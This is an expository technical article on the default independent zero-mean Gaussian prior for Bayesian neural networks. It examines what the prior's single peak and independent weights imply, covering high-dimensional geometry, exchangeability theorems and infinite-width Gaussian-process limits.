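# Hidden assumptions in the default Gaussian prior for Bayesian neural networks: one peak and independent weights

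## Bayesian neural networks and their default prior

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights and uses it for every prediction, while Bayesian training produces a distribution over settings and averages their predictions. The averaged prediction is less certain where plausible settings disagree. Bayesian training starts from a prior, which is the distribution over the weights before any data are seen. Since the early 1990s, the usual prior has been a Gaussian (the bell curve) centred on zero, with every weight independent of the others.

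### Networks and Bayes' rule

A feedforward network turns an input, say a list of ten measurements, into an output by way of a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually together with a constant, the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the sum. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write this for layer ℓ as

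g⁽ℓ⁾ = w⁽ℓ⁾ h⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾,  h⁽ℓ⁾ = φ(g⁽ℓ⁾)

where w⁽ℓ⁾ is the table of weights between the two layers and h⁽⁰⁾ is the input x. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the width of a layer is its number of units. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, max(0, a), which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. As a running example, take a ReLU network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units, one output and no biases. It has 10×100 + 100×100 + 100×100 + 100×1 = 21,100 weights. The symbol w without a superscript stands for the whole list.

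The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the observed data D. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior p(w):

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result, p(w | D), is the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data. The denominator p(D) is the average of the likelihood over the prior. It does not depend on w, so the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood. The prediction for a new input x′ is then

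p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw

A setting of the weights contributes little to this average if it fits the data badly or if the prior gave it little probability. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, warns against discounting the prior's effect here, as statisticians often do because a large enough dataset swamps the prior in many models. The theorem behind this practice has regularity conditions that many applications violate, and the prior can strongly influence the posterior in high dimensions with limited data.

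### The default prior in two forms

The default prior gives each weight wᵢ its own Gaussian with mean zero and variance σᵢ², and multiplies the densities together:

p(w) = ∏ᵢ N(wᵢ; 0, σᵢ²) = ∏ᵢ (2πσᵢ²)^(−1/2) exp(−wᵢ² / 2σᵢ²)

A distribution that is a product with one factor per weight is called factorised. This means the weights are independent, so knowing some of them gives no information about the rest.

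The formula does not specify the variances, and there are two conventions for setting them. The standard normal form sets every variance to 1. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe this as common practice, whatever the size of the network. The scaled form gives each weight in a layer with m incoming units a variance of σ²/m, for a constant σ², so the variance shrinks as layers widen. Ober and Aitchison (2020), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, compare the two as StandardPrior and NealPrior. The second is named after Radford Neal, who introduced the scaling in the 1990s.

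We can calculate how far apart they are for the example network. Let |x| be the length of the input vector, and first suppose that every weight has variance 1. The sum that reaches a unit in the first hidden layer is Gaussian with variance |x|². The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, so the mean square of the unit's output is |x|²/2. A unit in the second hidden layer adds up 100 such outputs, each multiplied by an independent weight of variance 1, so its sum has variance 100 × |x|²/2 = 50|x|². The third hidden layer and the output layer each multiply the variance by another 50, so the output variance is (100/2)³ = 125,000 times |x|². For an input of length 1, the standard deviation is about 354. Doubling the width would multiply the variance by eight. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the general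 factor as (m/2)^(l−1) for l layers of weights and hidden width m.

If the weights after the first layer instead have variance 2/100, each step multiplies the variance by 100 × 0.02 × 1/2 = 1, so the output variance stays at |x|² at any depth. The same holds at other widths if the weight variance is 2 divided by the width. The 2 compensates for the half that the ReLU discards. Engineers use the same rule, called He initialisation, to draw the random starting weights of ordinary ReLU networks, which is why Noci and colleagues use the term He-priors.

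Biases do not solve the problem. For a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and variance 1 for all parameters, Foong and colleagues put the prior standard deviation of the output at about 1,000 even at the origin, where the input is zero and the biases alone produce the output. They call this orders of magnitude too large for normalised data.

In a ReLU network without biases, the two forms differ only in the scale of the functions they produce, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by that constant. A random function from the standard normal form is therefore a random function from the scaled form, 354 times larger in the example. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, prove more generally that, without biases, the prior scales affect only the scale of the output.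 This still matters in classification, where the softmax function converts outputs into class probabilities, and larger outputs mean more confident predictions before any training.

Current practice does not always follow either convention. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses a zero-centred prior with standard deviation 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For the much larger ImageNet, it centres the prior on the weights of an already trained network, with standard deviation 0.05. This moves the prior's peak away from zero but still leaves it with only one peak.

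### The link to weight decay

Anyone who has trained a neural network in the ordinary way has probably used this prior without naming it. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + Σᵢ wᵢ² / 2σᵢ² + constant

The weights that minimise the right-hand side are the most probable weights under the posterior, called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) weights. The first term on the right is the usual training loss, which is cross-entropy for classification and, for regression with Gaussian noise, squared error up to a constant factor. The second term is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Its gradient is wᵢ/σᵢ², so each step of gradient descent shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion in addition to the update from the training loss, which is why the penalty is called weight decay.

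The variance of the prior sets the strength of the decay. With variance 1, the penalty is 0.5 wᵢ² per weight when the loss is summed over all training examples. Practitioners usually average the loss instead, and with 50,000 examples the matching coefficient is 0.00001. In the scaled form, a weight with variance 0.02 has a penalty of 25 wᵢ² under the summed loss, fifty times the penalty at variance 1.

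Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, use gradient descent with weight decay as their non-Bayesian baseline, a stand-in for the MAP weights under a Gaussian prior. But weight decay is equivalent to a Gaussian prior only for this single setting of the weights. Arbel and colleagues stress that finding the single best setting is not itself Bayesian, because a Bayesian method averages over many settings.

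### Ways to compute the posterior

Averaging requires the whole posterior, which has no closed-form expression. In the example network, p(D) is an integral over 21,100 dimensions. Practitioners therefore approximate, and most replace the predictive integral with a mean over a limited number of weight settings (100 in *probly*). Four approximation approaches are the most common.

Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the member q closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It does this by maximising the expected log-likelihood under q minus the KL divergence from q to the prior. In the most common version, mean-field variational inference, q is itself a product of independent Gaussians, one per weight.

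The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the MAP weights, which ordinary training with weight decay finds. The curvature of the log posterior there determines the Gaussian's spread, so it is narrow in directions where the posterior falls off steeply.

Markov chain Monte Carlo builds a random walk through the space of weights so that the walk's long-run distribution is the posterior, and uses the weight settings it visits as samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the version Neal brought to BNNs, uses gradients to make long moves. It is exact in the limit of an infinite run, but each step needs the gradient over the full dataset. Variants that need less computation estimate the gradient from small batches.

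Deep ensembles train several networks separately, from different random starting weights, and average their predictions. Although this method does not explicitly approximate the posterior, Cheng and colleagues group it with particle methods, which represent the posterior with a finite set of weight settings.

### Why this prior became the standard

Convenience explains most of it. Arbel and colleagues know of no theoretical evidence that a Gaussian is preferable to other priors, and trace its default status to its well-studied mathematical properties. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), a short tutorial, points to the simple form of its logarithm, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) to easy sampling and analytical tractability. Mean-field variational inference shows the benefit. If q gives a weight mean μ and variance s², and the prior gives it mean zero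 and variance σ², the weight contributes

½ [ (s² + μ²)/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²) ]

to the KL divergence. A computer can evaluate this exactly and differentiate it at almost no cost. With many other priors one has to estimate the same term by sampling.

David MacKay, whose 1992 work with the Laplace approximation helped to popularise BNNs, proposed zero-mean Gaussians for the weights, though with more structure than the present default. *Artificial Neural Network Modeling of Forest Tree Growth* describes his scheme as grouping the weights by their place in the network (input weights, hidden biases, output weights, output bias) and giving each group its own variances, which are also unknowns in the model. Fixing those variances in advance gives the default prior.

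Neal then asked what such a prior implies for the network's output as the hidden layer widens. He arrived at the scaled form, in which the variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the width. With this scaling, the network becomes a Gaussian process, a well-understood distribution over functions, in the limit of infinite width. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) notes that the argument does not apply to the first layer of weights, because the number of inputs is fixed by the problem.

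In 1995 Williams argued from the principle of maximum entropy for a Laplace prior instead, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian (and is unrelated to the Laplace approximation). It did not displace the Gaussian. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, called Gaussians with one common variance the "de facto standard" and cited examples from variational, sampling-based, Laplace-approximation and infinite-width work. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) even treats the normal prior as what defines a standard BNN.

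There is also a principled defence that a plain Gaussian is enough because the modeller's knowledge belongs in the architecture, such as the choice of a convolutional network for images. Fortuin reports this view before questioning it. Early studies on small networks found no conclusive evidence against the Gaussian. The weaker defence, that the prior is vague and so assumes nothing, has less support, since Cheng and colleagues state that the default is not a neutral assumption. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, speak of "convenience priors" and note that the field has no widely accepted way to select a better one, which may be why the default persists.

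### The two assertions

The logarithm of the default prior is, up to a constant, −½ Σᵢ wᵢ²/σᵢ². Each term is largest when its weight is zero, so the density is highest where all weights are zero and falls along every straight line away from that point, which makes the prior unimodal. Each term also contains only one weight, with no products such as w₁w₂, so the weights are independent, both within a layer and across layers.

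A prior can have either property without the other. A Gaussian with correlated weights still has a single peak. If each weight instead independently follows a density with two peaks, near −1 and +1, the joint density for the example network has 2^21,100 peaks.

The prior has one peak and independent weights, but the posterior need not have either property. The likelihood depends on products of weights in successive layers, so the weights are generally dependent under the posterior. The posterior also has many peaks, partly because some changes to the weights, such as swapping two hidden units along with their connections, leave the network's function unchanged. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with independent Gaussians. The phrase "independent Gaussian weights" can therefore refer to either the prior or this approximation, and evidence against one is not automatically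 evidence against the other.

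## What a prior with a single peak asserts

A mode, or peak, of a probability density is a point where the density is at least as high as at all nearby points. A distribution is unimodal if it has one peak and multimodal if it has several separate ones. A flat top, like that of a uniform distribution, counts as a single peak.

The default prior has exactly one peak, at w = 0, because its density falls along every straight line away from that point, whatever variances the modeller chooses. A network with all its weights at zero outputs zero for every input. In a ten-class image classifier, the softmax then gives each class a probability of 10%, whatever the image shows.

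No dataset removes this peak in the previous section's example network. The network has four layers of weights, so multiplying all the weights by a small number t multiplies the output by t⁴. Near zero, increasing t therefore hardly changes the fit to the data but lowers the log prior in proportion to t², so the constant network remains a local peak of the posterior, however badly it fits.

### High density and high probability

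Almost no network drawn from the prior resembles the one at the peak, where every weight is zero. For 10,000 weights, each with variance 1, the squared distance of a draw from zero is the sum of 10,000 squared weights. Each squared weight has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 10,000 and standard deviation 141. The distance is then about 100, with standard deviation 0.7, and about 99.5% of draws lie between 98 and 102. The density at zero is e^5000 times higher than at a typical draw, yet the probability that a draw lies within 90 of zero is below 10⁻⁴⁴.

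The explanation is volume. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) gives the density of the distance r in D dimensions as proportional to

r^(D−1) exp(−r²/2σ²)

The exponential comes from the Gaussian density and shrinks as r grows. The factor r^(D−1) is proportional to the amount of space at distance r and grows very quickly. In 10,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 99 has about e^−100 times the volume of a ball of radius 100. The product is largest at r = σ√(D−1).

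Mathematicians call this result the Gaussian Annulus Theorem, as in *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021), and Bayesian deep learning researchers call the thin shell of samples a soap bubble. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the bubble as vanishingly narrow, which is true relative to its radius, but its absolute thickness does not vanish. *StressDream* (2026), which applies the same result to video models, shows that the standard deviation of a sample's distance from the mean tends to 1/√2, or about 0.71, as the dimension grows.

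Under the standard normal prior, the shell for the example network's 21,100 weights lies about 145 from the origin. With the scaled variances that hold the output variance at |x|², the typical distance is about 37 and the shell is an ellipsoid. The 1,000 first-layer weights, under 5% of the total, then contribute more than 70% of the squared distance.

For 10,000 independent weights with mean 0 and variance 1, the prior almost always gives a mean square between about 0.96 and 1.04, and every direction from zero is equally likely. The weights taken together are therefore not near zero, even though the prior's single peak is there. Two independent draws are about 141 apart, while each is about 100 from zero, so a prior with one peak can still produce very different networks.

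The assertion about the mean square is strong for a prior with a reputation for vagueness. Fortuin argues that the standard Gaussian is informative, because it forces the posterior onto a thin spherical region that seldom reflects useful knowledge. Its influence on the posterior depends on the amount of data. Between distances 100 and 110 from the origin, the density falls by a factor of e^1050 and the available volume grows by a factor of e^953, so the prior probability falls by a factor of about e^97. With 50,000 training examples, networks at distance 110 can offset this with a log-likelihood that is higher by 0.002 per example. With 500 examples, they need an advantage of about 0.19 per example, which is much harder to find.

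Training with weight decay finds the MAP weights by maximising posterior density, so increasing the weight norm from 100 to 110 incurs the full penalty of 1,050, with no offset for the greater volume. It shrinks to zero any weight that the data leave undetermined, whereas in a posterior draw such a weight has its usual prior size.

### Peaks depend on the coordinates

Suppose that a programmer stores a number v for each weight and cubes it before use, so that w = v³. If w is standard normal, the density of v is

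p(v) = 3v² (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−v⁶/2)

The factor 3v² is the rate at which w changes with v, and it gives each interval of v the same probability as the matching interval of w. For example, w lies between −0.001 and 0.001 with probability 0.0008. The matching interval for v runs from −0.1 to 0.1, which is a hundred times wider, so the average density of v there is a hundred times lower than that of w. The density of v is zero at v = 0 and has two peaks, at ±(2/3)^(1/6), or about ±0.93.

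For the example network, the joint density of all the stored numbers has 2^21,100 peaks, but the network still computes the same functions with the same probabilities. Because the Bayesian prediction is an average over networks, it also stays the same for every dataset. Having one peak is therefore a property of the prior together with a way of writing down the network, not directly a property of the functions.

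The MAP weights, by contrast, do change. In terms of v, the penalty on a weight is v⁶/2 − 2 ln|v|, which is infinite at zero, so training with it would never set a weight to exactly zero. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) follows a common reading of the prior, in which weights with high prior density correspond to more regular functions and weights with low density to functions better avoided. That ranking depends on the choice of coordinates, because cubing changes the ranking without changing any of the functions.

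Some practical networks store a length and a direction for each unit's incoming weights, so the peak's dependence on coordinates is not limited to examples that may seem contrived, such as cubing. For a unit with 100 incoming weights of variance 1, the density of the length peaks at √99, or about 9.95, rather than at zero. A linear change of coordinates preserves the single peak because it stretches the space equally everywhere. For example, *BALI* (2024), which computes the posterior layer by layer, divides the inputs to each layer by the square root of their number and then uses priors of the same scale in every layer. This is the scaled form of the default prior in different units, so it has the same single peak.

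Peaks are harder to define for functions than for weights, because a density needs a notion of volume and infinite-dimensional function spaces have no ordinary one. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) uses weak modes instead, which are defined by comparing the probabilities of small balls of equal radius around different functions. A function f* is a weak mode if, as the radius shrinks to zero, no other function's ball holds more probability than the ball around f*. Where an ordinary density exists, the weak modes are its highest points. The definition does not involve weights, but it does depend on how one measures the distance between functions.

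### Borderline cases

A prior can be non-Gaussian and still have one peak. Suppose each weight has an even chance of coming from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 or from one with standard deviation 1, both centred on zero. The mixture has a sharper centre and heavier tails than a single Gaussian, and its fourth moment is 5.9 times its squared variance, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Both component densities peak at zero and decrease on either side, so the mixture does too. Finding that trained weights are not Gaussian is therefore not evidence that their distribution has several peaks.

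A mixture of two components with different centres can also have a single peak. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ has two peaks only if the centres are more than 2σ apart. Halfway between the centres, at a distance a from each, the curvature of the density has the sign of a² − σ², so the density dips there if a is larger than σ and peaks there if a is smaller. The dip deepens gradually as the centres move apart. With centres 1.9σ apart there is one peak. At 2.1σ there are two, but the dip is less than 1% deep, and at 3σ the density in the middle is still 64% of its value at the peaks.

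The threshold is the same in any number of dimensions, because the two components differ only along the line through their centres. With 10,000 weights, a prior whose two centres are 3σ apart has two peaks along the line through them and is an ordinary Gaussian in the other 9,999 directions. Two priors can therefore be almost the same despite having different numbers of peaks, or very different despite having the same number.

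### What one peak in the weights implies for functions

A simple prior on the weights can give an oddly shaped distribution over the functions the network computes, which are what the modeller cares about. The smallest example has one input, one linear hidden unit and one output, so f(x) = w₂w₁x. Both weights are independent standard normals. The slope z = w₁w₂ has mean 0 and variance 1 × 1 = 1, like a standard normal, but its fourth moment is 3 × 3 = 9, compared with 3 for a standard normal.

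The density of the slope z is K₀(|z|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function. This density has a narrow, infinitely high spike at zero and heavy tails. The slope is within 0.1 of zero in 22% of draws, against 8% for a standard normal, and beyond ±3 in 2% of draws, against 0.27%. If the hidden unit has a ReLU, the output at any given nonzero input is exactly zero in half of all draws.

The effect grows with depth and shrinks with width. A chain of four such weights has variance 1 and fourth moment 3⁴ = 81. If the network instead has m hidden units side by side and the scaled variances, the fourth moment is 3 + 6/m, which approaches the Gaussian value of 3 as m grows, consistent with Neal's infinite-width result. For the example network, with three ReLU layers of 100 units, the fourth moment of the output is 3.47 times its squared variance, so the prior on a single output is close to Gaussian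 at such widths. Cheng and colleagues note more generally that simple priors on weights can accidentally induce complex and unintuitive distributions over functions.

These examples all still peak at zero, but Gaussian weight priors can also produce distributions over functions with more than one peak. Rochussen and Fortuin obtained such distributions from Gaussian weight priors that they had learned from data.

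Predictions after seeing data can also have several peaks. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They replaced the Gaussian prior on the first layer with 200,000 fixed, equally probable draws from it, and kept a Gaussian prior on the output weights. The prediction is then an exact mixture of 200,000 Gaussians, each weighted by how well its first layer explains the data. With 100 inputs, the predictive density had several peaks for some combinations of width and dataset size. When the number of training examples was close to the width, one draw often had most of the weight, which left a single peak.

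However, a prior made of 200,000 isolated points differs from a continuous Gaussian with one peak. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that under the Gaussian, networks between the sampled ones might fill the gaps and merge the peaks. They add that even then, an approximation built on one good candidate would understate the uncertainty.

### The argument from one peak to a wrong prior

Cinquin and colleagues write that the default prior "carries incorrect beliefs about the posterior (uni-modality, independent weights, etc.)". They do not spell out the reasoning about peaks. Written in full, it needs a premise that the short version leaves out:

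- The default prior has one peak.
- The posterior has many peaks.
- A correct prior has as many peaks as the posterior.
- Therefore the default prior is incorrect.

In the usual coordinates, the default prior has one peak and the posterior has many. *BALI*, for example, gives the number of equivalent posterior peaks under a standard normal prior as the product of the factorials of the layer widths. But the argument also assumes, without stating it, that the prior and posterior must match, and that assumption is false.

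For example, suppose we measure the slope of the network with two weights once and get y = 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The posterior then has two peaks, near (0.995, 0.995) and (−0.995, −0.995), because the data constrain only the product of the weights, which does not change when both signs flip. If the measurement were y = −1, the peaks would be near (0.995, −0.995) and (−0.995, 0.995). A prior with peaks at the first pair of points would match the posterior for y = 1, but choosing it would require knowing the measurement in advance.

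In fact, a prior with one peak is always the average of its own posteriors, however many peaks they have. The rules of probability give

p(w) = ∫ p(w | D) p(D) dD

where the average runs over all the datasets that the model itself could generate. In the example, two-peaked posteriors in different places add up exactly to the round Gaussian. Finding many peaks in the posterior is thus what someone who holds the default prior should expect.

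Real datasets do not come from the model, so the average posterior over real datasets can differ from the prior, and a large difference would be a valid objection to the prior. *Calibrating your confidence* describes a consistency condition on the prior and considers common choices of architecture, likelihood and prior unlikely to satisfy it. But such a mismatch concerns where the probability lies, and counting peaks cannot detect it.

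*Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of sampling methods, describes how the prior can merge two peaks in the posterior by raising the probability of the region between them. The study still found several peaks across a range of prior variances.

*Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024) proves that the posterior gathers around the truth as data accumulate, under a mild condition on the prior density that does not involve the number of peaks. Independent, hierarchical and correlated Gaussian priors all meet this condition. A uniform prior on weights between −1 and 1 is unimodal, like a Gaussian, but fails the condition because its density is zero outside that range. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) studies the symmetries of the posterior in detail and still advocates a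 Gaussian with one common variance.

These results do not answer every objection to the default prior. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, one of the two works that Cinquin and colleagues cite for their claim, point out that guarantees for unlimited data help little when the dataset is fixed, because a bad enough prior can then make the posterior arbitrarily inappropriate. They regard the weights as uninterpretable, and object that practitioners adopt independent standard normals by default rather than as a belief about the weights.

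A sound version of the argument would claim that the default prior gives too little probability to networks that fit real data well, or too much to implausible ones, instead of relying on the number of peaks. Cheng and colleagues cite 2022 work in which priors that gave too much probability to implausible networks affected predictive performance.

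## What independent weights assert

The default prior is a product with one factor per weight, so the weights are independent. Two other properties are easy to mistake for independence. Weights are uncorrelated if, for every pair, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. They are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution.

Independent weights with finite variance are always uncorrelated, and they are exchangeable if they also share the same distribution. The other implications fail:

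- Independent weights need not be exchangeable. In the scaled form of the default prior, a first-layer weight of the example network has variance 1 and a second-layer weight has variance 0.02. A value of 0.5 is ordinary for the first and 3.5 standard deviations out for the second, so swapping the two changes the joint distribution.
- Exchangeable weights need not be uncorrelated. If each of two weights is the sum of its own standard normal number and one that both have in common, their correlation is 0.5.
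- Uncorrelated weights need not be independent. Weights that share a random variance are the standard example.

### A layer with one random variance

Suppose a fair coin toss sets the variance s of all 100 weights in a layer to either 0.2 or 1.8. Given s, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Each weight has mean 0 and variance 1, as under the standard normal prior. The weights are uncorrelated because the mean of w₁w₂ is zero for both values of s, and they are exchangeable because reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

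The weights are not independent, because the size of one carries information about the size of the others. The mean of w₁²w₂² is the mean of s², which is 1.64, whereas independence would require 1. An observer who sees 50 of the weights will find a mean square near 0.2 or near 1.8 and can infer s almost with certainty. The predicted variance for the other 50 is nine times as large in the second case as in the first.

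Under independent standard normals, the 100 weights lie at a distance of about 10 from zero. With the shared variance, they lie at about 4.5 or about 13.4, and rarely near 10. The joint density still has a single peak, at zero.

Jointly Gaussian weights are independent whenever they are uncorrelated, which isn't true of weights in general. That may be why people who work mainly with Gaussian priors use "uncorrelated" and "independent" as synonyms. If a layer's weights share a random variance, they are jointly Gaussian only when that variance is known, so they can be uncorrelated but still dependent.

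### One peak without independence, and independence without one peak

Priors fall into four kinds according to their number of peaks and the dependence between their weights.

| | Independent weights | Dependent weights |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | The default prior | A Gaussian with correlated weights |
| Several peaks | A product of two-peaked densities, with 2^d peaks for d weights | A mixture of narrow Gaussians around different networks |

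One example for the lower right cell is a prior that puts half its probability near a trained network with weights a and half near another with weights b. The covariance between weights i and j is then (aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)/4, so the weights are dependent whenever the two networks differ in at least two weights. Knowing one weight can be enough to tell which network it belongs to, and therefore the approximate values of all the others.

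The prior in the upper right cell is closer to the default than it looks. Suppose a modeller feeds the network the sum and difference of two neighbouring pixels, each divided by √2. Independent weights with variance 1.8 on the sum and 0.2 on the difference are equivalent to weights on the original pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Whether the weights are independent therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, as does the number of peaks. For first-layer weights, choosing coordinates amounts to choosing how to prepare the inputs.

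### Interchangeable hidden units support less than independence

Swapping hidden units does not change the network's function, so a modeller has no reason to treat the units of a layer differently in advance. Assuming that the units are exchangeable also does not restrict the prior over functions, because averaging any prior over all orderings of the units makes it exchangeable without changing the probability of any function.

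A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti describes what follows from exchangeability. Let uⱼ be all the weights attached to unit j in a network with one hidden layer. If the list of units could be extended without end and remain exchangeable, then

p(u₁, …, u_m) = ∫ p(θ) ∏ⱼ p(uⱼ | θ) dθ

for some random quantity θ. The units are independent once θ is known, and otherwise dependent through it. In the layer with the coin toss, θ is the variance. The condition about extending the list matters. For example, m weights whose sum must be zero are exchangeable, but each pair has correlation −1/(m − 1), and no infinite list can have that property.

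Independence is the special case in which θ has a single possible value, so assuming it means assuming that the modeller already knows θ. Neal (2022) shows how much this can matter in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, a set of seminar slides. Functions drawn from a network with 1,000 hidden units are much wigglier when the input weights have standard deviation 5 than when it is 1. Since the modeller seldom knows how wiggly the true function is, Neal gives the standard deviation its own prior, spread over a few orders of magnitude. The weights then share a random scale, so Neal does not assume independence in applied work, although his theorem on wide networks relies on independent Gaussian weights.

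For a layer between two hidden layers, the symmetry of the units justifies even less independence. In the example network, this layer's 10,000 weights form a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. Relabelling units permutes whole rows or columns and leaves the function unchanged, but swapping two individual weights generally changes it. Around 1980, David Aldous and Douglas Hoover extended de Finetti's theorem to such tables. In their result, each entry can depend on four random quantities: one shared by the whole table, one shared by its row, one shared by its column, and one specific to that entry. Under the default prior, each weight depends only on the last of these.

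### When independence forces a Gaussian

If two or more weights are independent and their joint density depends only on distance from zero, they must all be Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance. John Herschel used this argument in 1850 for measurement errors, and James Clerk Maxwell used it in 1860 for the velocities of gas molecules.

The proof for two weights is short. Let f be the density of each weight. Independence makes the joint density a product, and symmetry makes it a function g of the squared distance from zero:

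f(w₁) f(w₂) = g(w₁² + w₂²)

Setting w₂ = 0 gives f(w₁)/f(0) = g(w₁²)/f(0)². If h(a) is the logarithm of g(a)/f(0)², the equation becomes h(a) + h(b) = h(a + b). The only continuous solutions are straight lines through zero, h(a) = −ca, so f(w) is proportional to exp(−cw²).

Both premises are necessary. Weights can be independent but follow a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, and the weights of the coin-toss layer have the same density in every direction but are not Gaussian either. The result therefore justifies the default prior only if the modeller has separate reasons to assume independence and rotational symmetry.

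Rotating the incoming weights of a first-layer unit has the same effect as rotating the input, so assuming rotational symmetry is reasonable when the input's axes are arbitrary, as with positions in space. It is harder to defend for columns such as age and income. Keeping the symmetry for any number of weights but dropping independence gives a wider class of priors, in which the weights are Gaussian with one shared random variance, as Isaac Schoenberg showed in 1938.

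### Many independent units add up to a Gaussian process

The largest known effect of independent weights on a network's function occurs when the network is wide. A network with one hidden layer of m units has output f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ(x), where hⱼ(x) is the output of unit j and vⱼ is its outgoing weight, with prior variance σ²/m. Under the default prior, the m terms are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as m grows, as long as each term has finite variance.

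The same argument covers the outputs at any finite set of inputs taken together. In the limit, the random function is a Gaussian process, which means that its values at any such set are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between two of them is the kernel,

K(x, x′) = σ² E[h(x) h(x′)]

Neal points out that one can repeat the argument layer by layer for deeper networks. Convergence to the limit is fairly slow. *Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks* (Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan, 2025) cites a bound on the distance from the limit that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, so halving the bound takes four times as many units.

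For ReLU networks without biases, the kernel has a closed form, which Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, state for one hidden layer. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, the correlation between their outputs is

(1/π) [ √(1 − ρ²) + (π/2 + arcsin ρ) ρ ]

With one hidden layer, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32. Reapplying the formula to this value for each further layer gives 0.49 for two hidden layers and 0.60 for three. A very wide version of the example network therefore has an output correlation of 0.60 for such inputs before it is trained on any data.

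The data do not change these numbers. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior of a wide network also converges to the posterior of the Gaussian process. For regression with noise variance s², its mean prediction is

K(x′, X) [K(X, X) + s²I]⁻¹ y

where X holds the training inputs and y the training targets. Everything to the left of y depends only on the inputs and the kernel. The targets therefore have no influence on which training examples count as similar to the new one, and this is the sense in which the features are fixed.

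This happens because each outgoing weight is of order 1/√m, so the output hardly responds to any single unit. Neal describes hidden units as "individually of no importance". As m grows, the data provide less information about each unit's incoming weights, while the prior on them stays as strong as before. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes the neurons as remaining frozen at their prior.

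### The objection that nothing learns a representation

Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, argues that the fixed kernel removes a central reason for using deep networks. Engineers often train a network on a large dataset such as ImageNet and reuse its internal representation for a task with fewer examples. An infinitely wide Bayesian network cannot benefit from this reuse, because its representation is the same before and after training. Aitchison suggests this may explain why infinite Bayesian networks perform worse than finite networks trained in the ordinary way.

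A small experiment by Aitchison supports the mechanism. The model was a linear network with one hidden layer and ten outputs, trained on 20 four-dimensional inputs. Aitchison generated the targets with a similar network. When that network received the same inputs multiplied by 100, or only the first of their four dimensions, the model's assumptions about how the data arose were wrong. In both cases, the probability of the data under the model and the quality of its predictions peaked at a finite width and declined beyond it. A narrow network can adjust its kernel to correct for such an error.

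The available adjustment depends on how much the kernel varies under the prior. For deep linear networks, Aitchison derived a variance proportional to depth divided by width and confirmed it by sampling 10,000 networks. The ReLU example network behaves similarly. The mean squared output of its last hidden layer has a prior standard deviation of about 40% of its mean, which falls to about 4% at a width of 10,000.

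Aitchison also examined a residual network (a deep image classifier with shortcut connections) trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent. Its representation was close to one that groups images by label, and far from that of the corresponding infinite network. This is limited evidence about Bayesian networks, because the training method may have produced the representation. In the paper's linear analysis, MAP training pulls the representation towards the labels at any width, whereas this pull weakens in posterior samples as width grows. Aitchison also notes a lack of reports that extra width harms ordinary classifiers, as one would expect if they resemble MAP networks.

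The objection applies to infinite width under a particular scaling, and changing either assumption weakens it. In the infinite-width limit, the width grows while the dataset stays the same size. With 50,000 training examples, the example network, which has 100 units per layer, is far from that limit. *Lecture notes* (2026) reports that when width and data grow in proportion, the kernels of deep linear networks act as if only their overall scale had changed. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the sums reaching each unit then follow a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. The distribution approaches a Gaussian as the width becomes large relative to the dataset.

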